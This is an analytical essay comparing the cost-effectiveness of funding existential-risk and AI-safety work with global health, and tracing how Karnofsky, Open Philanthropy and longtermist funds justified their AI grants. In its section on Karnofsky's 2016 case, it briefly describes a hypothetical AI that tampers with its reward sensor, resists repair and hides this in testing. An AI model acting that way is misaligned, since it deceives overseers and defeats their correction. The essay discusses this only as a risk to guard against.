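Thorstad's critics also point out that nobody has to be sure of the forecast. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that the huge expected value disappears only if you think there is essentially no chance of the risk ever falling to almost nothing. The arithmetic supports this. If you give a 1% chance to a two-century period of peril followed by a risk of one in a million per century, that possibility alone makes a 10% cut in risk worth 160 centuries. However, this large value comes from a scenario that you think is 99% likely to be wrong.

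### Tarsney's two futures

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney measures how much of the case comes from scenarios like that. He imagines a foundation that could spend $1 million either on public health programmes in poor countries, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life, or on trying to reduce existential risk.

He deliberately uses a low estimate of how much the money reduces the risk. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on reducing the risk for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

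A successful rescue might not matter for ever. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. After any such event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If these events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the rescue still matters after *t* years with probability e^(−*rt*), so *r* works like a discount rate on the future.

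In Tarsney's "steady state" model humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually. Apart from a limit of 500 million years on how long the planet stays habitable, the sum is simple:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ *r* = 0.00012 ÷ *r* healthy years.

To beat the 10,000 years from public health, *r* has to be below about 0.000000012 per year, or roughly one in 800,000 per century. Tarsney considers this limit extremely demanding, because the chance of another intelligent species evolving might alone exceed it.

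In his other model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around an average star. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and *r* only has to be below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century, which is much easier to believe, though not obviously true. The result depends just as much on his other cautious assumptions. If $1 million buys a one in 10 billion reduction in risk, and people in the solar system eventually produce a hundred times as much value as they do now, the argument holds in the Earth-bound version at any *r* below 0.6% per year.

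He then assigns probabilities to different values instead of choosing single ones. He assumes a one in a thousand chance of space settlement and, if it happens, a one in a thousand chance that *r* is no more than one in a million per year. With nothing else changed, reducing existential risk becomes 47 times as good as public health. If he also allows a one in a million chance of as many simulated minds as Bostrom imagined, and a one in a hundred chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light, it becomes at least 160 billion times as good.

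Work on the far future therefore has a much higher expected value, but that advantage can depend on very unlikely events. Tarsney thinks the advantage over public health might rest on a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, which invites the charge of fanaticism. The probability is this low partly because he is cautious about what a million dollars can do. For someone who thinks the money buys a one in 10 million reduction in risk and that space settlement is likely, he puts the figure at perhaps 10⁻⁸ or more.

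His comparison also assumes that a health programme's value lies mainly in the near future. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) challenge the idea that only survival has effects that last much longer. Using standard population models, they conclude that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective, even for a philanthropist who gives all generations equal weight.

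### Risk aversion and shorter horizons

Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares the causes effective altruists support, studied the same problem in 2023. Its series of reports, *The CURVE Sequence*, explores alternatives to maximising expected value. It also examines whether someone who does maximise expected value has to put existential risk above everything else. The researchers found this unclear, because the result changes dramatically with the assumed pattern of risk and the time horizon.

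One report uses contractualism, a family of moral theories that compares the claims of individuals instead of adding up benefits, and suggests scoring charities by the "strength-adjusted moral claims addressed per dollar spent". Others consider donors who dislike risk, which can make a grant more or less attractive depending on the risk they want to avoid. If a grant has a one in 10,000 chance of saving everyone alive, a donor who hates achieving nothing will value it much less, because it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A donor who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world will value it more, because it makes the worst one less likely.

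Rethink Priorities also began building a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool for comparing work in different areas. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* notes approvingly that the tool does not count any effects that existential-risk work has after the year 3023. If about 10 billion people live in each century until then, the cutoff leaves 10¹¹ lives, which is a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ but still more than ten times the number of people alive today.

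A hard cutoff is a crude way to give long-range estimates less trust. Karnofsky's formula for shrinking a rough estimate seems to offer a smoother way, because forecast error grows with distance into the future. But *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside review by an economics blogger, points out that if the uncertainty in the prior grows as fast as the uncertainty in the estimate, an estimate about the year 3000 should shrink no more than one about next year.

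### A cost-benefit test for governments

In Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the next century accounts for about 0.000001% or less of the value that an existential catastrophe would destroy. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley exclude all value beyond the next century and still conclude that the American government should spend more on prevention. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy when the paper came out.

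They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, they put the risk at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

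Their package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of that would go on protection against pandemics, and up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. They assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in a few steps:

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million people in expectation.
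- American agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for safety or accept as extra wages for dangerous work. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

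Both of the final figures exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With a higher value per life and a lower discount rate as well, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost.

The 0.1 figure is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but it is a judgement they have no measurements to support.

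Their result also concerns whether a government should fund the package, which is a different question from whether a donor should. At $400 billion for 181,500 lives, the package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. If we count all 5 billion people, it costs $80,000 per life, or $16,000 on the more hopeful estimate. That is a good price for a government used to paying $7 million per life, but a poor one for a donor who can save a life with bednets for $4,000. The AI part might do much better than the whole package. Its $10 billion would match bednets if it lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points.

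Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a limited role. It would favour refuges, which do little for most people alive today but could let a few survivors outlast a disaster and rebuild. They suggest that longtermists should persuade citizens to pay for these voluntarily, and note that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. A government that gave the far future overwhelming weight would go further and impose heavy burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office.

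They think this extra spending would achieve little anyway, because the best measures would already have funding and because safety measures partly duplicate one another. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point, but by only a quarter of a point if another measure has already halved the other chance.

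They also expect longtermists to do much of the lobbying. Everyone benefits from a safer world, but hardly anyone gains enough personally to spend years campaigning for one. Concern for future generations could therefore motivate the campaigners even where the policy can be justified without it.

### What a billion dollars might buy

A donor can do a similar calculation with everyone alive today. As an illustration, suppose that $1 billion lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000:

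8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives, at $1,250 each.

If the same money lowers the chance by only 0.0001 points, it saves 8,000 expected lives at $125,000 each.

In 2021, GiveWell's cheapest way to save a life was vitamin A supplements, at about $3,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 333,000 people, so the AI spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.0042 percentage points, or about one in 24,000. At $5,000 per life, it breaks even at 0.0025 points, or one in 40,000. Vitamin A and bednets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so the AI spending would have to lower the risk somewhat more to match them in years of life.

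Writers have used both of the illustrative figures. Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point, the same rate as in the $1,250 example. The $125,000 example matches an assumption in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. Tarsney also derives a range from a 2017 biosecurity paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. An EA Forum post, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, uses an old 80,000 Hours estimate that $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%, and assumes 30 years of spending and a 10% risk. The table converts these and earlier figures to the same units.

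| Estimate | Cut in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's deliberately low figure | 0.000000002 | $6.25 billion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, low | 0.0000000064 | $1.95 billion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, high | 0.00008 | $156,000 |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | 0.0001 | $125,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.00025 | $50,000 |
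| Greaves and MacAskill, AI risk of 0.1% | 0.001 | $12,500 |
| Todd | 0.01 | $1,250 |
| 80,000 Hours, older AI figures | 0.033 | $375 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's method, AI risk of 10% | 0.1 | $125 |

*Every row assumes that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The estimates cover different risks and periods.*

The highest cost is 50 million times the lowest. Without the top two rows, which come from very pessimistic assumptions, the range is still more than a thousandfold, and it includes the break-even point. None of these figures comes from observing how safety spending changed the risk, because nobody can observe that. A grantmaker can count the papers a grant produced but cannot check whether the chance of catastrophe fell from 10% to 9.999%.

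The two rows for Greaves and MacAskill differ only in the assumed level of AI risk. At 0.1%, bednets save more present lives per dollar, so a donor has to count future people to justify choosing AI safety. At 10%, the present lives saved are enough to justify that choice. The level of risk cancelled out in Thorstad's simple model, but here the present lives saved per dollar are proportional to it, so doubts about AI risk directly weaken the present-generation case. Thorstad (2026) raises such doubts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He grants that power is useful for many goals, but denies that the leading arguments show AI systems would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

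People who work on these problems disagree about whether the case for reducing existential risk depends on the far future. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* found that existential-risk work is about as cost-effective as near-term work if only present lives count. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, guessed that helping people and animals directly would probably do at least as much good, though he had not done the calculations. In the replies, Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project wrote that, by his group's rough estimates, catastrophe prevention was hard to beat even over ten years, although the estimates left out animals. Ryan Greenblatt argued that people alive now could have lives more than a thousand times better if advanced technology goes well, which is also Bostrom's present-generation argument. Greenblatt conceded that on some narrow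 versions of the view, speeding up AI might be the better investment.

Whether the far future is needed also depends on how much has already been spent. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks* guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk is very cost-effective, but that donations made after tens of billions have been spent will achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar. If the first billion saves present lives at $1,250 each, saving a life with later donations would cost between $12,500 and $125,000. A donor could fund the first billion for the sake of people alive today and still need the far future to justify later spending.

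## What the funders gave as their reasons

A donor can decide to fund AI safety by counting the people alive today or by counting 10¹⁶ future people, so we can't infer a particular funder's reasoning from the arithmetic alone. The funders' own documents help explain their reasoning, and the most complete set comes from Holden Karnofsky. In 2012 he argued publicly against donating to the best-known AI safety charity. Four years later he made AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy, and he published his reasons along the way.

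### Turning down the Singularity Institute

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he began meeting people who would later be part of the effective altruism community, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. They pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and told him that AI was an especially important risk to reduce. When he tried similar arguments on his friends, most thought they seemed "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

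On its blog, GiveWell (2010) acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and regretted that so many people laughed at the subject. But it did not consider the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) a strong opportunity for donors.

*Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gave his reasons for doubting the institute, which hoped to work out a "Friendly" goal for a superintelligent machine to pursue. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred brilliant experts had checked the design, because nobody could test it before switching the machine on. He thought it safer to build AI as a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver without acting on it. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter. He was worried about the organisation itself too,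 partly because it had lost more than a fifth of its 2009 budget to theft.

Supporters of the institute often told Karnofsky that its weaknesses mattered little, because its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that the institute's most prominent people, including Yudkowsky, also rejected the argument. Vast stakes could not have settled the dispute anyway, because Karnofsky believed that the institute's work, if it affected extinction risk at all, would increase it. On that view, a grant looks worse the more future lives are at stake.

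He objected more to the charity than to the cause. He called reducing global catastrophic risks a promising area. GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, already planned to study it. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk set money aside for organisations they might want to support later.

### Limited weight for Bostrom's argument

Two years later, Karnofsky (2014) responded in *The Moral Value of the Far Future* to repeated questions about his view of this reasoning. He saw "no obvious analytical flaw" in the claim that a hugely populated future outweighs everything else. But he gave it "only limited weight", because it relied on specific, largely speculative predictions about the distant future. He did not consider such an argument "robust", and thought it would be irrational to let it dominate his decisions. This was an example of the cluster thinking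 he had described a few weeks earlier.

Karnofsky also said that even someone who accepted the argument completely would not know from it what to fund. Since a long stagnation could be an existential catastrophe, almost any contribution to prosperity or knowledge might count as reducing existential risk. He thought that the developments that look best in hindsight, such as the steam engine, came mostly from people taking good opportunities in front of them, and he knew of few great successes by people acting on theories about the distant future. A donor who cared enormously about future generations could therefore still choose bednets if she saw no good way to make a huge difference directly.

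In the same post, Karnofsky broadly accepted that most of the good his organisation did might come through its effects on future generations. Without that belief, he wrote, he would probably have favoured aid to poor people in developing countries, and he would have been far more interested in animal welfare. His interest in catastrophic risk in 2014 therefore depended on future people mattering a great deal, but not on their being so numerous that nothing else counts.

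Karnofsky suspected that people who see "a large amount" of value in the future might act in much the same way as people who see "an overwhelming amount". That is plausible for a funder deciding whether to look into a new field, but less so for one deciding how much to spend on it.

### What changed his mind about AI

Open Philanthropy's account of why Karnofsky changed his mind is mostly about his view of experts. In 2012 he assumed that any important topic would have qualified experts, and that computer scientists who ignored MIRI probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked on AI. From them he gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing those concerns.

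In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it, because MIRI had made similar arguments for years with little success. Instead, the book received much favourable attention, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that the problem was real. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher using his own argument about tools. After a 2015 conference on AI risk, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had expected did not exist.

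Changes in the technology had also weakened his argument. Researchers were excited about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. These methods seemed to make it easier to build an agent than a tool, and they produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect.

Open Philanthropy's staff started looking into AI because the potential stakes were high and few philanthropists seemed to be paying attention, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of a first brief investigation. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

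None of these reasons depends on how many people could live in the future. The far-future argument may still have influenced Karnofsky indirectly. He credited people in effective altruism with much of what little attention AI risk had received, and the people who first told him about the risk had presented reducing it as the way to act on Bostrom's argument. If that argument drew them to AI, it contributed to the case that Karnofsky later accepted for other reasons. We can't tell from his account whether someone else would have made that case without them.

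He also came to trust these people more as he got to know them. He found that staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute rarely appealed to infinitesimal chances and expected to argue for probabilities of at least 1% or at least 10%. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, and thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part.

### The 2016 case for making AI a priority

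*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI would not need a human-like mind. It could qualify by doing everything human scientists do to develop a technology of that importance, by doing most of the world's paid work at a similar cost to human workers, or by causing a big enough change in surveillance or weapons.

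Karnofsky estimated "with moderate robustness" that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and "with high robustness" that there was at least a 1% chance. He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would still give a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident it would give at least 1%.

The most useful survey Karnofsky knew of had asked leading AI researchers by what year there would be a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs. Their median answer was 2024 and their mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that they had answered off the cuff, and he put more weight on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three fairly junior AI researchers who were also his friends. He acknowledged the risk of relying too heavily on them.

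He explained that if he had not believed the 20-year estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but not such a high priority.

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause by Open Philanthropy's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He thought it important mainly because terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse very powerful AI, or a highly capable system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think an accident on that scale was very likely, but thought the stakes might make even a modest probability very important. He also considered the cause neglected, as he knew of no other private funder of similar size concentrating on these risks now that Elon Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit research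 company.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because research on a technology that might be a century away could easily be wasted. The shorter timeline and learning about technical problems that researchers could already work on both reduced this worry. For example, a system that learns to maximise a reward might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then resist anyone who tries to repair it. It might show no sign of this in testing, until it had enough access to the real world.

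Before publishing, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke to 25. About three-quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few prominent researchers they suspected of being sceptical declined to talk. Most of those they spoke to had not thought much about the risks. The conversations made Karnofsky slightly more positive about the cause. That seems about right, because they were good evidence that researchers would tolerate safety work but weak evidence that AI was dangerous.

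Open Philanthropy's "bet" for 2016 consisted mainly of senior staff time, because Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make. He preferred work that could be useful in many different scenarios, and he particularly wanted more technically trained people thinking about the risks. This made the plan robust to mistakes about when transformative AI would arrive and what form it would take, but not to different moral views, which the post does not discuss.

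The reasoning rests on expected value. Karnofsky called AI "something of an outlier" in importance for an organisation that works in "an expected-value framework" and is interested in unlikely scenarios with very large effects. Open Philanthropy had considered American policy reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought the stakes in AI were so much higher that they more than made up for there being only a 10% chance of the work becoming relevant within 20 years.

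He did not multiply anything by the number of future people, and the comparison may not need it. As an illustration, suppose that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the world of 2016, with about 7.4 billion people, that gives

7.4 billion × 0.1 × 0.05 = 37 million expected deaths.

A policy reform worth $300 billion a year would produce $6 trillion over the same 20 years. At $7 million per life, the American government figure that Shulman and Thornley use, $6 trillion is worth about 860,000 lives, or roughly a fortieth of the loss from AI. This compares only the sizes of the two problems, and a foundation would also need to know how much of each it could solve.

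Karnofsky may still have been thinking about the long-term future. He wrote that misuse of AI could have "long-lasting or even permanent effects" on the world, and only two years earlier he had said that concern for future generations was what drew him away from global poverty. What he published fits two explanations. Concern for future generations may still have been necessary to his case in 2016 but gone unmentioned, or his new view of how soon AI might arrive may have made the present-generation case strong enough on its own.

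### Funders who put the long run first

The FTX Future Fund was much more explicit about the long-term future. When it launched, the Future Fund (2022) described its purpose as supporting ambitious projects "to improve humanity's long-term prospects". According to Metaculus' *Future Fund*, a profile on a forecasting site, it looked for projects with a clear answer to how they would improve humanity's odds of "surviving and flourishing for thousands of years or longer". A malaria charity would struggle to answer that, however many children it saved. The fund's choice of causes therefore depended on valuing the long-run future.

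The fund's staff used the same standard to defend decisions that surprised people. When a reader asked why the fund's mission mentioned only humanity, the staff replied that animals matter too, but that the main way to help them in the long run is to influence humanity's path. Another reader asked why economic growth was on the list. The staff thought growth looked good from a longtermist point of view, although they had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks.

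The fund also welcomed long shots. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, quoted the fund's advice that a project could "probably fail, as long as the upside is big enough". This advice is weaker evidence of longtermism than it might seem, because venture capitalists choose start-ups in much the same way. Open Philanthropy took a similar approach, "hits-based giving", and applied it to causes with no special connection to the far future.

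Even at the Future Fund, the number of future lives did not determine how much AI mattered compared with other risks. Later in 2022 the fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved its main estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI) past certain thresholds. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

| | Lower threshold | Fund's estimate | Upper threshold |
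|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 15% | 35% |
| Both, multiplied as a rough guide | 0.7% | 3% | 16% |

Even the lowest probability in the bottom row, 0.7%, comes to 70 trillion lives when multiplied by 10¹⁶ future lives. Stakes that large put AI on the list for a fund that already cared about the far future, but they didn't help it choose between AI and, for example, engineered pandemics. Both could destroy the same future, so its value cancels out of the comparison. The fund's choice therefore depended on ordinary forecasts of how likely each catastrophe was and how much anyone could do about it.

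Open Philanthropy sought the same kind of help the following March. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays that would influence Open Philanthropy's views on one of two questions, the first about the probability of AGI.

The Long-Term Future Fund made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI and pandemics, to improve the long-term course of civilisation. It also sought to "promote, implement, and advocate for longtermist ideas". This second aim depended much more on concern for the far future than the first did. Someone who worries only about people alive today could want to pay for the fund's AI safety research, but would have little reason to pay for the spread of longtermism.

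The fund's later history supports this. It closed in 2026, according to EA Forum's *Long-Term Future Fund*, and was replaced by EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which focuses primarily on "reducing global catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". EA Funds expected the two funds' scopes to overlap substantially, though not exactly. If donors can support many of the same AI projects without reference to the long-term future, those projects probably did not need it as a justification.

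In 2022 Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Giving What We Can launched the Longtermism Fund to bring longtermism to a wider public. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* described the Long-Term Future Fund as an excellent choice for people who already knew a lot about longtermism, and said the new fund was meant to make sense to everyone else. The organisers hoped to follow the path of GiveWell, which had attracted more than a hundred thousand individual donors. They also offered donors the benefit of spreading the idea, hoping that the value of future generations would come up more often when people talked to friends, voted or chose careers.

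Jaan Tallinn's reasons are harder to classify. He was a major donor to MIRI and helped to found both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said he would like to see practical safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it started to behave abnormally. He admitted that such tools were hard to value when nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. They disagreed about whether the research would be useful, which doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe would mean the loss of seven billion lives or 10¹⁶. The name of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money, suggests a concern for the long run, but people who care only about themselves and their children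 also want humanity to survive.

### Stated reasons and private motives

People choose their public reasons with an audience in mind. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that alarming publicity about AI could lead to bad regulation and turn AI researchers against safety work. A foundation with those worries has good reason not to mention trillions of unborn people in public, even if some of its staff find that argument persuasive. The Future Fund may have felt the opposite pressure, because many of the people it hoped to attract were already longtermists. The funders' stated reasons could all be sincere and still leave out others they believed.

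People at the same foundation may also support a grant for different reasons. One employee might propose it for the sake of future generations, and another might approve it because she is afraid for her own generation. Karnofsky noted in 2014 that his colleagues did not fully agree about the far future and that he was speaking for himself. In 2016 he described his views as fairly but not perfectly representative of the staff working on AI. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who provided the money, could have had other reasons.

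Karnofsky's most useful statements are about what he would have done if he had believed something else. Unlike a list of reasons, they bear directly on which premises were necessary. But they are guesses about decisions he never had to make, and people are often wrong about how they would have acted.

### Funding both progress and safety

Nearly a decade later, Berger and Oehlsen, leaders of Open Philanthropy, explained its work on AI largely in economic terms. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* (2025), which the organisation still publishes under its new name, Coefficient Giving, they argued that markets underprovide safety because everyone benefits from it and no company can collect the full reward. They added that competition tempts AI companies to cut corners and that governments have been slow to respond.

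Open Philanthropy expected the median outcome from AI to be good, probably very good, yet it spent most of its AI budget on preventing harm. It reasoned that the worst cases are very bad, that markets badly neglect them, and that it is small compared with the rest of the AI world. Its "central reason" for investing in AI safety was that preventing large-scale catastrophes is valuable in itself, an argument that does not involve future generations.

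The same organisation also funds work to speed up scientific and economic progress, and Berger and Oehlsen cited an estimate that each dollar spent on research and development returns about $14 to society. Bostrom's reasoning implies that safety should come far ahead of such progress, but Berger and Oehlsen looked for "a pragmatic balance". Such a balance is easier for a funder that practises worldview diversification, because it never lets one moral view control the whole budget.

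The funders were also supporting research on how to make science work better, which could speed up the creation of dangerous pathogens. Their colleague Matt Clancy had found that the benefits of science far outweighed its forecast dangers if he set aside the most extreme disasters, but Berger and Oehlsen saw no principled reason to set those aside. So they decided to devote about 20% of that portfolio to projects that should also help with biosecurity, which they believed was enough for the portfolio as a whole to improve biosecurity on balance. Someone who gave the far future overwhelming weight would question why the other 80% wasn't going to biosecurity too.

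## Rules for dividing money between present and future

Open Philanthropy could pay for both scientific progress and AI safety because it had stopped ranking all its grants on one scale. It used to require every grant to look better than giving the same money to some of the poorest people in the world. By the end of 2016 this rule was hard to apply, Karnofsky explained in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, because money the foundation saved might later do far more good than GiveWell's top charities could do now. He imagined four ways this might happen: a new view of the far future, a new view of animals, a large and urgent need in a field such as AI, or something nobody had thought of. If each had an independent 10% chance of revealing a use for the money five times as good as those charities, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Saved money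 would then be worth about 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a gift to the charities today.

A decision about bednets depended partly on the moral value of people who don't exist yet, and Karnofsky's views on that were too unstable to guide particular grants.

### Several worldviews, one budget

He had proposed a way round the problem two weeks earlier, in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It mixes beliefs about facts, morality and method, such as how far to trust a rough calculation. One of his examples combined total utilitarianism with the argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

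Karnofsky began with the case against splitting money between causes, using an example about hens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of life for about $100. Campaigns to get hens out of cages spared about 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen gained two years that were 25% better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if hens don't matter. The two causes are roughly equal only if the moral weight of a hen falls in a very narrow range, so one of them is probably much better than the other. A funder who doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing seems to have good reason to put all its money into the cause it guesses is better.

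Karnofsky's first answer was that this reasoning ignores a kind of uncertainty he had. Some people argue that the far future should come first even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for it are misguided, because so much is at stake in the other 1%. Karnofsky thought this left them no realistic way to change their minds. Taking everything into account, including doubts about expected value itself, he tended to see the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark".

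His second answer was that money has diminishing returns. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and an equal share of the budget does 1 unit of good in nine of them and 5 units in the best. Then

- everything on the best worldview: 2 × 5 = 10 units;
- an equal share for each: 9 + 5 = 14 units.

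This argument for spreading money works only if the worldviews are fairly close in value. If the best one is *k* times as good as the others, concentrating the money yields 2*k* and spreading it yields *k* + 9, so spreading is better only when *k* is below 9. Karnofsky accepted that diminishing returns would probably not matter if one worldview offered opportunities that were orders of magnitude better. Astronomical-stakes reasoning implies that one does, so this argument can't justify withholding part of the budget from that worldview.

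In his "veil of ignorance" argument, Karnofsky imagined people with different values agreeing on how to use money before any of them knows who will have it. As an illustration, suppose ten people each have an equal chance of receiving the whole fortune. If the winner spends it all on her own cause, she gets 2 units of good by her own standards and the others get nothing, so each person can expect 0.2 units. If they agree to share, each gets 1 unit for certain. Everyone would therefore agree beforehand to share, even though the winner gives up half of what she could have achieved. A longtermist would agree too, even if she thinks each of her units is worth 10¹⁰ of anyone else's, because that number multiplies both what she could lose by sharing and what she could gain.

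The remaining reasons were practical. A foundation with experts in several fields can change direction quickly if its views change, and can advise donors who don't share its best guess. Its staff can apply lessons from causes with quick results to causes without them. Journalists can more easily see what it is trying to do. It can also learn more about its own judgement from ten long shots in different fields than from one, because ten failures would suggest that something was wrong. Karnofsky didn't recommend any of this to someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

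### Separate pools

In a January 2018 Open Philanthropy update, Karnofsky turned the principle into a tentative budget plan. He proposed dividing the capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. In a "long-termist" pool, the standard would be how much a grant improved the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation. In the near-termist pools, it would be benefits that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, or it might include future people up to a cap of 10 to 100 times the present population. Benefits to animals would count in only one of the two near-termist pools.

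An alternative was to give each worldview a probability and rank all grants by expected value. Karnofsky's first objection was that the result can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. If value is measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, which is enough for chickens to dominate the budget. If value is measured in chicken lives, a person is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number, so people dominate the budget instead. He found the first method more natural but knew of no principle that ruled out the second, and he thought the same problem arose when comparing present people with future ones.

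He also thought the method begged the question. Many people reject longtermism because they distrust radical conclusions drawn from speculation about the distant future. Ranking by expected value would handle their doubt with a calculation in which a speculative figure about the distant future determines the result.

Another objection was that a strict ranking could rule out unusually good opportunities. In one of Karnofsky's hypothetical cases, cage-free campaigns do the equivalent of 5 human life-years of good per dollar, and GiveWell's charities do one for every $500. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million life-years for $1 million. The treatment is a thousand times better than the usual ways of helping people, but a strict ranking would still put the money into cage-free campaigns. Karnofsky thought a funder should pay for the treatment, and that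 the intuition was even stronger when the alternative was spending on the far future.

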